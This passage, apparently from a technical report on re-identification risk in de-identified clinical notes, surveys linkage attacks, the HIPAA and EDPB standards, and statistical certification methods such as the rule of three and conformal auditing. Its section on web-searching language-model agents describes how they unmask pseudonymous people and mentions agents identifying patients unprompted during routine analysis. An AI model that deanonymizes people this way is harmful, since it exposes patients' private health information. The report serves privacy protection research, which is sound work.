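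The most important omission from the six attributes is age, and leaving it out probably makes the estimated risk too low. Safe Harbor allows ages under 90 to stay in notes, and many notes state them. In the example above, suppose the 30 people in the group are spread over about 60 possible ages. Knowing the patient's age would usually narrow the group to one or two people and raise the chance of a correct pick from 0.33% to about 8%.

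The linkage attack that Maier and colleagues tried on German discharge letters provides little evidence either way, because it barely worked even on the original text.

### DIRI: matching notes to patient profiles

An earlier test from Weill Cornell Medicine, *DIRI* (Morris, Campion and colleagues, 2024), gave the attacker a much more detailed profile of each patient, with up to 14 fields, including record number, date of birth, street address and date of death. One neural network turned each cleaned note into a list of numbers, and a second did the same for each profile. The system then chose the profile whose numbers best matched the note's, whereas the NYU attacker picked at random.

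The team de-identified the notes of patients with heart failure using Philter, a ClinicalBERT tagger and Deidentify's neural tagger, which its developers had built for Dutch records. They masked more and more of the text to see how well the attack still worked. ClinicalBERT protected patients best, but after it had masked more than 20% of the text, the attack still matched 9% of the notes to the right patient in a database of several thousand.

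The 9% figure comes from an unusual set of notes. When the team used the first note in each patient's file, the system matched only 5%. They then selected notes with the most profile fields near the beginning and let the model read more of each note, which raised accuracy on the training notes to 90%. Notes selected this way probably also retain more identifiers after cleaning.

Morris and colleagues found that about half of the correct matches on heavily masked notes depended on quasi-identifiers. In one case, the patient's age, sex and city matched only one person in the database. Safe Harbor requires hospitals to remove the city, so the redaction missed an identifier that the list already covers. The team had no hand-marked notes, so the study cannot show how much of the risk came from missed identifiers and how much would remain after perfect redaction. The NYU argument concerns the risk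 after perfect redaction.

The attack also missed easy matches. About half of the lightly masked notes that it assigned to the wrong patient still contained an address, record number or date of birth. A better attacker would have used these identifiers, so 9% is not an upper limit even for lightly masked notes.

Morris and colleagues suggest that hospitals mask more text until the attack matches fewer than, for example, 1% of patients. On their notes, that would mean masking more than 20% of the text. Only about 7.5% of the words in the i2b2 2006 summaries were identifying, so a hospital that followed this advice could lose much clinical information.

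### Barth-Jones on the governor's records

Privacy researchers have long cited the case of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, who collapsed at a college graduation in May 1996. A state commission had released hospital data on state employees without their names. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on the list shared his birthday, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. The case influenced the Safe Harbor rules.

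Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, argues that the voter list proved much less than people assume. It had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000, so Sweeney could not rule out an unregistered man with the same birthday. Barth-Jones calls the belief that attackers have a full list "the myth of the perfect population register". With 174 men aged 50 in the ZIP code, the chance that nobody else shared Weld's birthday was

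(364/365)^173 ≈ 0.62.

By this calculation, the match had a 38% chance of being wrong. But the calculation counts all 174 men, and the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones puts the share of Cambridge adults who were unregistered at 35%. If the same share applied to these men, about 61 remained, and the match had about a 15% chance of being wrong. Even so, the news reports, which gave the date of admission and the diagnosis, were better evidence than the voter list.

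Barth-Jones argues more broadly that HIPAA has since made such attacks much harder. With only the details that Safe Harbor lets a hospital release, Weld would have matched about 7,300 other people. In a 2011 government test, statisticians tried to match about 15,000 hospital records, cleaned under Safe Harbor, against a commercial database. The hospital system confirmed two matches, or 0.013%. Even with the most cautious assumptions about what an attacker might know, the estimated risk was below 0.22%.

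NYU's 0.34% is not far above that cautious estimate, although the two studies used different data and methods. The result therefore does not show that notes are much riskier than the kind of tables Barth-Jones discussed. The NYU attack also assumed a perfect register, which Barth-Jones says real attackers almost never have.

Ford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about free text held in secure research environments. They cite a review that found only six published attacks on health data, none of them on clinical notes, and they know of no report of a patient re-identified from MIMIC-III, an earlier version of the MIMIC data. The lack of published cases is reassuring but weak evidence, because someone who identified a patient to embarrass or blackmail them would have no reason to publish the method.

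### Attackers that search the web

Barth-Jones also argued that identifying people isn't worth the skill, time and expensive data it requires. Language models have weakened that argument. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with internet access that identifies the people behind pseudonymous online profiles with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours.

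In a newer study, *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested the kind of attacker that the NYU team left out. They wrote 822 invented interviews based on real people who had described their work on Reddit and linked to pages about themselves. They then removed the names and asked language models to identify each person, with up to ten web searches. The five best set-ups each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

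The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct names from wrong ones. Across the six strongest set-ups with web search, 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those marked high-confidence. An attacker could use these ratings to discard most of the wrong guesses, which the NYU attacker had no way to do.

Masking names gave little protection. Wen and Li used Presidio to mask 143 interviews whose participants at least one model had already identified, and at least one model still identified the participant in 85.3% of them. The models' average success rate fell from 75.1% to 62.0%. Wen and Li also trained a small model on records of earlier attacks to find the phrases that had identified people, such as a role combined with a particular project. Deleting those phrases lowered average success to 35.1% and changed only 2.6% of the characters. Redaction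 can therefore remove some of the remaining content that Jiang and colleagues describe, although Wen and Li did not measure how useful the text was afterwards.

These rates do not apply to ordinary patients, because the people in the test had described their careers online, while few patients publish details of a hospital stay. When Wen and Li searched 1,250 real interviews about people's work, they found 43 probable matches (3.4%), which they could not confirm without the true names. The patients most like the people in the test are those whose accidents or illnesses have been in the news, such as Weld and the 35 people whom researchers matched to hospital records in Washington State.

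Keeping the notes in a secure environment without internet access would block the searches, but a model could still identify people using information from its training. Three open models, which anyone can run on their own computers, identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees without any search.

Jiang and colleagues and Barth-Jones disagree about the size of the risk, but both want controls on the people who receive the notes. The NYU team recommends stricter access for riskier data, with regular audits, and Barth-Jones recommends contracts and legal penalties for attempting re-identification. Those penalties are aimed at people who identify patients on purpose. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tests whether language-model agents can also identify people during ordinary analysis, and Wen and Li report that it found they can. A researcher who asked an agent to summarise a set of notes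 could then learn a patient's name without trying to.

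## What can be certified: legal standards and statistical guarantees

Every tool described above misses some identifiers, so a hospital can't certify that a large set of notes contains none. It can make a weaker claim in four ways. It can meet a legal standard, which decides whether the notes still count as protected data. It can read a random sample of the cleaned notes and estimate an upper limit on the share that still contain identifiers. It can set the tool's threshold by conformal risk control, a method that keeps the average error on new notes below a chosen level. Or it can test the notes against a specified attacker and count the people whom that attacker could not rule out as the patient.

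| Assurance | What it covers | What the hospital can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harbor | Listed identifiers in the data | None remain |
| Expert Determination | The chance that an expected recipient identifies a patient | It is "very small" in an expert's judgement |
| Random sample of n notes with no leak | The share of all notes that leak | It is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence |
| Conformal risk control | The average share of identifiers missed per note | It is at most α on average |
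| Conformal privacy audit | One attacker's shortlist of candidates | It includes the patient with probability at least 1 − α |

### Safe Harbor and a known miss rate

Safe Harbor sets no acceptable miss rate. According to HHS, a hospital must remove a listed identifier from anywhere in a free-text note if it is recognisable as one. An item such as "5/97" is doubtful because it could be a date or a ratio. But any reader would recognise "Joan Pell" in the note about Ruth Huntington, so a tool that leaves her name in has not met the standard for that note. HHS also rules out keeping parts of identifiers, such as patients' initials or the last four digits of a Social Security number, although deid's developers had read the list as allowing initials.

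The hospital must also have no "actual knowledge" that the remaining text could identify someone. HHS defines this as clear and direct knowledge and gives four examples:

- The record lists the patient's occupation as former president of the state university.
- The recipient works for the hospital and would recognise a relative from the details of a complicated series of operations.
- The patient gave birth to an unusually large number of children at once, and the press reported it.
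- Someone has told the hospital that the recipient has a table or algorithm for identifying the patients.

General awareness of the research does not count as actual knowledge, even if a hospital's staff have read the New York University study and someone could copy its attack.

HHS does not discuss tools with a measured error rate. Suppose that a hospital's own test finds an identifier in one cleaned note in a hundred and the hospital then releases 100,000 notes. About 1,000 of them will contain a listed identifier, and the hospital knows this without knowing which ones. On a plain reading the release does not qualify, because Safe Harbor requires removal, not a good attempt at it. (HHS does mention a "good faith effort", but only in the example about the university president.)

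The actual-knowledge test also gives hospitals a reason not to test their tools, since a hospital that never does so knows less about the identifiers its tool misses. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises HHS, heard testimony that many people neither understand the actual-knowledge test well nor follow it. The committee's *Recommendations on De-identification of Protected Health Information under HIPAA* (2017) called for periodic research into how well Safe Harbor works. It also recommended that hospitals keep a record of their method and risk assessment whichever route they choose.

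### A very small risk

Expert Determination suits an imperfect tool better, because the expert can count missed identifiers as part of the risk. HHS gives no number for a "very small" risk. It argues that the same data can be safe with one recipient and risky with another, so the expert must set the limit for each recipient. The expert may take into account a contract that forbids re-identification, and must document the analysis and show it to regulators on request. Scaiano and colleagues' calculation for the Michigan notes is one way to do this analysis.

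NCVHS found no consensus on who counts as an expert, which methods are best or what "very small" means, and added that experts were expensive and in short supply. The HHS guidance, last reviewed in February 2025, still gives no number for "very small". Two experts could therefore lawfully reach opposite conclusions from the same notes and the same miss rate.

Some experts put an expiry date on their certificates because computing power and public data change. HHS does not require this, and it does not consider data already released unsafe just because the certificate has expired. An expert only has to reassess the risk before the hospital releases more data. NCVHS was less confident and called de-identification a temporary state, since a new dataset can expose people in an old one. The web-searching agents described in the previous section support the committee's view, and a hospital cannot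 take back notes it has already published.

According to *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, the 2016 guidelines from Ontario's privacy commissioner do give a number, a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one in 11. The guidelines cover structured data, such as tables, where a program can delete the whole column of names. Removal from clinical notes misses some names, so a hospital that uses the threshold for notes has to say whether it applies to each record or to the average. If the threshold applies to each record, a note that still names its patient fails, because the risk to that patient is close to 1. If it applies to the average, as many as 9% of the notes could name their patients.

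### The European draft

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has no equivalent of the Safe Harbor list. Information is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify the person it concerns. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, has drafted *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) to explain how to apply this definition. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) reports that the board adopted the draft on July 7, 2026 and took comments until October 30. The final version will replace an opinion from 2014.

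The main change is that the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the European Data Protection Board followed the EU Court of Justice's decision in *EDPS v SRB* on this point. A hospital that keeps the original records can match a cleaned note to its patient, so the note may remain personal data for the hospital while being anonymous for a researcher elsewhere. A missed name would probably make the note personal data for the researcher too, because a full name identifies the patient.

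European regulators may also give contracts less weight than American regulators do. *Anonymous to whom* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, warns that the draft requires more evidence from an organisation that relies on a legal ban on re-identification, or on the recipient's supposed lack of interest in re-identifying anyone. If the final version keeps this requirement, European hospitals will have more reason to measure how many identifiers their tools leave behind.

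### Three hundred notes without a leak

The simplest way to measure leaks is to draw cleaned notes at random and have people search them for leftover identifiers. Suppose that they read n notes and find none. If a share p of all the hospital's notes leaked, the chance of finding no leak in n notes would be (1 − p)^n. The highest p that still has a 5% chance of producing this result satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n,

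because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 notes and no leak, the hospital can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of its notes leak. A claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 notes.

With one leak in 300 notes, the upper limit on the leak rate rises to about 1.6%, and the hospital would need about 470 notes with only that one leak to claim a limit of 1%. The 95% confidence level also applies only to a single test. A tool that leaks in 1% of notes passes a 300-note test about 5% of the time, but it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five such tests. A hospital that rewrites its prompt after every failure and tests again on new notes could therefore pass by luck, even if the rewrites did not reduce leaks.

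The rule covers only leaks that readers notice. If they notice a leaking note with probability d, the limit after n clean readings is 3/(nd). If readers caught 81% of leaking notes, the rate at which clinicians found identifiers in deid's nursing notes, the limit after 300 clean readings would be 1.2% instead of 1%. A second, independent reader would bring it back close to 1%.

### Why words are the wrong unit

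When no leaks are found in 300 notes of 500 words each, the rule of three limits the leak rate to one note in 100. Applying the rule to the 150,000 words in those notes would give a limit of one word in 50,000. The limit per note is more meaningful because a leak anywhere in a note can expose the patient, and words in the same note are not independent trials.

A tool tends to find either every mention of a surname or none. Suppose a test set has ten patients, and each patient's surname appears 30 times. If the tool finds all 300 mentions, the result is closer to ten independent successes than to 300. The 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate is then about 26%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent successes would give.

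Notes on the same patient may also not be independent. If a tool left no identifier in any of PhysioNet's 2,434 nursing notes, the upper limit on its leak rate would be 0.12% if the notes were independent, but 1.8% if only the 163 patients were. A hospital that releases many notes on each patient should therefore sample patients, read all of each patient's notes, and count the patient as exposed if any note leaks. A hospital that releases a single short report per patient can sample reports.

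### Choosing a threshold by conformal risk control

A sample tests a tool at one fixed setting. Conformal risk control also chooses the setting. The hospital needs a tool with a threshold, such as a tagger that deletes every span whose probability of being an identifier is at least t. Lowering t makes the tool delete more. For each marked note i, the loss L_i(t) is the share of the note's identifiers that the tool misses at threshold t, so it lies between 0 and 1. The hospital picks the highest t for which

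(L_1(t) + … + L_n(t) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, proves that the expected loss on the next note is then at most α. The proof needs no assumption about how good the tool is or whether its probabilities are accurate.

The invented figures below are for 499 marked notes and a target of 1%.

| Threshold | Total loss on 499 notes | (Total + 1)/500 | Meets 1%? |
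|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13.2 | 2.84% | No |
| 0.10 | 6.0 | 1.40% | No |
| 0.03 | 3.6 | 0.92% | Yes |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 0.62% | Yes |

The hospital would choose 0.03, because it meets the target with fewer needless deletions than 0.01.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next note, whose loss nobody knows yet. Suppose someone did know it and chose the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 notes was at most α. The hospital assumes the worst possible loss, which is 1, so its threshold is no higher than that one and its tool misses no more. If the new note is of the same kind as the marked ones, it is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is no higher than their average.

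The extra 1 also sets a minimum sample size. Even if the tool misses nothing in the marked notes, the formula gives 1/(n + 1), so a target of 1% needs at least 99 notes and a target of 0.1% at least 999. At these minimum sizes, a single missed identifier rules out the threshold. With 999 notes and a 1% target, the total loss can be as high as 9, for example from nine notes in which the tool missed every identifier or 90 in which it missed a tenth of them.

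### What the loss should count

Hulsman, Comte and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection*, used this kind of loss for a program that looks for nodules, or small growths, in lung scans. They limited the share of nodules missed per scan and explained why the share pooled across all scans can mislead. If a program finds nine of ten nodules in one scan and one of two in another, it has found 83% of all the nodules but an average of 70% per scan. A program with a good pooled score can therefore miss a large share of the nodules in patients who have only a few. Pooled recall in de-identification likewise gives most weight to long notes full of dates, so missing the only name in a short letter hardly affects it.

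The average share of identifiers missed per note is a weak measure of exposure, because it can be low even when many notes leak an identifier. A hospital that wants to limit the number of leaking notes can define the loss as 1 if a note has any identifier left and 0 otherwise. If it considers a stray date harmless, it could count only patients' names and record numbers.

The stricter loss may make the target impossible to meet. In Houston, even the best model with the HIPAA prompt left some identifying information in at least 35% of the notes. If no threshold satisfies the formula, the hospital needs a better tool or has to withhold the notes.

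With the all-or-nothing loss, 99 notes without a leak satisfy conformal risk control at 1%, but the rule of three gives a limit of 3% for the same notes. Both are correct, but the 1% is an average over many hypothetical hospitals that each mark their own 99 notes, and some of those hospitals would have a tool that leaks in more than 1% of notes. The rule of three gives a limit that holds for 95% of such hospitals. A hospital that plans to release its notes once, and cannot correct for an unlucky sample afterwards, has good reason to prefer a limit like the rule of three's.

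### How the assumptions fail

**New notes have to resemble the marked ones.** The formal condition is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the marked notes and the new one is equally probable. A new record system, department or template can break it. A threshold calibrated on discharge summaries would not have protected Google's tagger from the unfamiliar record numbers in radiology reports. The condition also fails if developers calibrate the tool on notes they used to tune it, such as the 100 that the Houston team studied while writing its prompts.

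**The marking has to be complete.** Identifiers that the annotators overlook, as they did many in Houston, don't affect the loss, so the true miss rate can exceed α however many notes the hospital marks. Experts also disagree about what to mark. Hulsman and colleagues' program found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan, but could not efficiently find those that only one radiologist had marked. Similarly, if only one of three annotators marks "TCH", the hospital has to decide whether to include it in the answer key, and the guarantee depends on that decision.

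**The limit applies to an average.** Hulsman and colleagues suggest telling radiologists that the program should miss at most a given share per scan, "on average over future scans". An average of 1% allows much higher miss rates for a minority of patients. If a tool misses 40% of identifiers for the 2% of patients whose names are unfamiliar to it, and 0.2% for everyone else, the average is still just under 1%. Such gaps occur, as with the tagger that found only about half of Bengali names. A hospital can calibrate a separate threshold for each group, but a 1% target then needs at least 99 marked notes per group, and someone has to decide which groups matter. HHS describes experts as trying to find the record most vulnerable to identification, and an average does not identify that record.

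**The guarantee requires that a stricter setting never miss more identifiers.** Lowering a tagger's threshold meets this condition because it only adds deletions, but changing a prompt can also remove them. In Houston, the local prompt lowered MiniMax's recall, and even with Sonnet it could miss a name that the HIPAA prompt had caught. The proof then fails, and Angelopoulos warns that the original guarantee can fail arbitrarily badly in such cases.

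### Certifying a prompt

Angelopoulos offers a replacement guarantee for settings that are not nested, but it is too loose for this purpose. It adds an allowance to α that shrinks slowly as the number of marked notes grows. For a choice between two prompts and deleting the whole note, the allowance is about six percentage points with 1,000 marked notes. Reducing it to half a point would take about 200,000. These figures are worst-case and assume the notes are independent draws.

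Testing the prompts one at a time is more practical. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) used Learn-Then-Test, which treats each setting as a separate hypothesis. Before looking at any results, they ordered the settings from most to least cautious. They then tested whether each one met the target and stopped at the first that did not. The settings that passed meet the target with a chosen confidence, even if a stricter setting misses more than a looser one. The minimum sample size comes from the same arithmetic as the rule of three. For a target of 15% with 95% confidence, it is 19 documents, because 0.85^19 is just below 0.05. For a target of 1%, it is 299.

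A hospital could also give a language model a threshold by running it several times, or by running several detectors, and counting how many runs or detectors flag each word. Deleting every word with at least three votes also deletes every word with at least four, so the settings are nested and the original formula applies. The Erlangen team varied the number of votes required but did not calibrate it. If too many names get no votes, no setting will meet the target.

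Any step added after the threshold can void the guarantee. Bedi and colleagues show this for a program with two filters, where a filter added after the other was calibrated can remove items that the calibration counted as found. DeidSharp's balanced setting has the same structure, since a language model can reject what the tagger found. If a hospital calibrated only the tagger, the guarantee would not be valid once the language model was switched on, so it would have to calibrate both steps together.

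### The nearest medical applications

None of the de-identification tools in the earlier sections comes with this kind of guarantee. The closest examples are for other tasks on medical text, and their results suggest what a hospital would have to give up to get one.

*CARE* concerns summaries written by a language model. One part of the system finds important sentences that the summary left out and shows them to a clinician. The loss is the share of these omissions that it fails to show, which closely resembles the share of identifiers missed per note. With a target of 15%, the average loss ranged from 2.0% to 10.4% across five collections. To keep it that low, the system had to show clinicians 26% to 29% of the source sentences in the two collections with shorter documents, and 62% to 72% in the other three. De-identification tools generally separate identifiers from other text far better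 than this system separates omissions, but a target of 1% could still mean deleting much of the text in a difficult kind of note.

The labels in that study came from another language model, GPT-5, so the guarantee depends on their accuracy. When two clinicians marked omissions in some of the same documents, their agreement (as an F1 score) was 0.85 on one collection and 0.72 on another. GPT-5's agreement with the clinicians was 0.80 and 0.66, respectively.

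*Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) studies a task closer to identifier detection, in which language models from 2025 list the drugs, conditions and findings in medical text. Shrestha and Kim averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the words in each item and accepted items above a threshold without human review. They chose the threshold to limit the share of accepted items that are wrong. In de-identification, this would control precision but not recall, so it would not limit the share of identifiers missed.

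On 1,000 US drug labels, 97.7% of GPT-4.1's items were correct, so the method accepted all of them at a 3% error target. Accuracy varied widely by section, however. In the sections on use in children, only 74.3% of the items were correct, and no threshold could reduce the error rate to 5%. On 100 radiology reports, the models were overconfident. At a 5% target, the method rejected every item from both GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and at 10% it rejected 59.3% of GPT-4.1's items and 19.6% of Llama's.

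Even then, 12.4% of the accepted GPT-4.1 items and 13.0% of the accepted Llama items in the test were wrong, more than the 10% target. One test can exceed an average limit by chance, but the method also has two weaknesses. First, it picks the lowest threshold that meets the target on the calibration data, without a correction like the extra 1 in the formula above. Second, raising the threshold can either increase or decrease the share of errors among accepted items, and this is one of the cases for which Angelopoulos had to derive a separate guarantee. A hospital should therefore check a certified threshold on more marked notes before relying on it.

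### A certified list of suspects

The methods above limit missed identifiers, but the New York University experiment showed that a note can point to its patient without any. *Conformal Privacy Auditing* measures this remaining risk for a specified attacker, in five steps:

1. The auditor builds a database of candidates, such as a hospital's patient list, and a program that reads a cleaned document and gives each candidate a probability. If a language model reveals no probabilities, the auditor asks it many times and counts the answers.
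2. For each document in a calibration set, where the auditor knows the true person, the score is the total probability of that person and everyone the attacker ranked at least as high.
3. The auditor sorts the n scores and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff. With 99 documents and α at 5%, this is the 95th smallest.
4. For a new document, the auditor adds up the probabilities from the top of the ranking and keeps every candidate whose running total is no higher than the cutoff.
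5. The resulting shortlist includes the true person with a probability of at least 1 − α.

For example, suppose the cutoff is 0.80 and the attacker gives the top three candidates probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.15. The running totals are 0.50, 0.70 and 0.85, so the shortlist has two people.

The researchers tested the method on court cases, biographies, descriptions of people and blog posts, but not on clinical notes. The table gives results for 95% shortlists. The attacker compared the words in each released text with those in the candidates' profiles.

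| Released text | What the attacker's profiles contain | Correct first guess | Median shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court cases | Basic case data | 5.2% | 1,268 (everyone) |
| Court cases | Keywords | 97.3% | 1 |
| Court cases, quasi-identifiers also removed | Keywords | 87.2% | 4 |
| Biographies | Biographical details | 36.2% | 264 of 1,000 |
| Descriptions of fictional people | The original descriptions | 50.0% | about 170 of 400 |
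| Blog posts | Ten other posts by each author | 20.9% | 176 |

A short list is much stronger evidence of danger than a long list is of safety. When the list for a court case has one name, the attacker has in effect identified the person. In the biographies, the attacker could not narrow the list below 264 candidates with 95% confidence, yet its first guess was right more than a third of the time. The cutoff has to be high enough to cover the documents on which the attacker does badly, which lengthens the lists for the documents on which it does well.

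*Conformal Privacy Auditing* suggests that a data holder could withhold any document whose list is shorter than some minimum, and compares this with Ontario's threshold of 0.09. One divided by the length of the list is below 0.09 when the list has at least 12 people, so the typical biography would pass easily. But an attacker who names the right person 36% of the time poses four times the risk that Ontario's threshold allows. The paper warns that one divided by the length of the list is not a probability of re-identification, so a hospital that used the method should also report how often the attacker's first guess is right.

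The length of the list also depends on the confidence level. For the court cases with quasi-identifiers removed, the median list had 19 people at 99% confidence, four at 95% and one at 90%. A hospital that sets a minimum list length would have to fix the confidence level in advance, because otherwise it could make any document pass by raising the level.

### Dependence on the declared attacker

The first two rows of the table cover the same court cases and differ only in what the attacker knew, yet the shortlist shrank from everyone to one person. A certificate is therefore meaningless unless it describes what the attacker knows.

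The guarantee also lapses when the set-up changes. The researchers calibrated the method so that 95% of its lists would include the true person, then tested it under different conditions. The share was 92.3% when they calibrated on lightly redacted court cases and tested on more heavily redacted ones, and 83.5% when they calibrated with ten known posts per blogger and tested with one. The researchers treat a new prompt, model or copy of the web as a new attacker that requires new calibration.

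The person also has to be in the database. To save computing time, the researchers tried scoring only the 50 most likely candidates for each fictional character. Those 50 left out the right one in 16% of cases, and the share of lists that included the true person fell to 84%. With 200 candidates, the share rose to 97%. A hospital would have the same problem if its candidates came from an incomplete register, such as the voter list in the Weld case.

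The attackers in these tests were also weaker than those a hospital might face in late 2026. They matched words between texts, sometimes using clues picked out by a language model. Clues from Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, shortened the median list for biographies from 264 to 189, while clues from a similar Qwen model made no difference. Results with GPT-5, the strongest model tried, matched those without clues to the last digit, which suggests that its clues never changed the search. A certificate against a word-matching program would give a hospital no assurance against web-searching agents like those Wen and Li tested.
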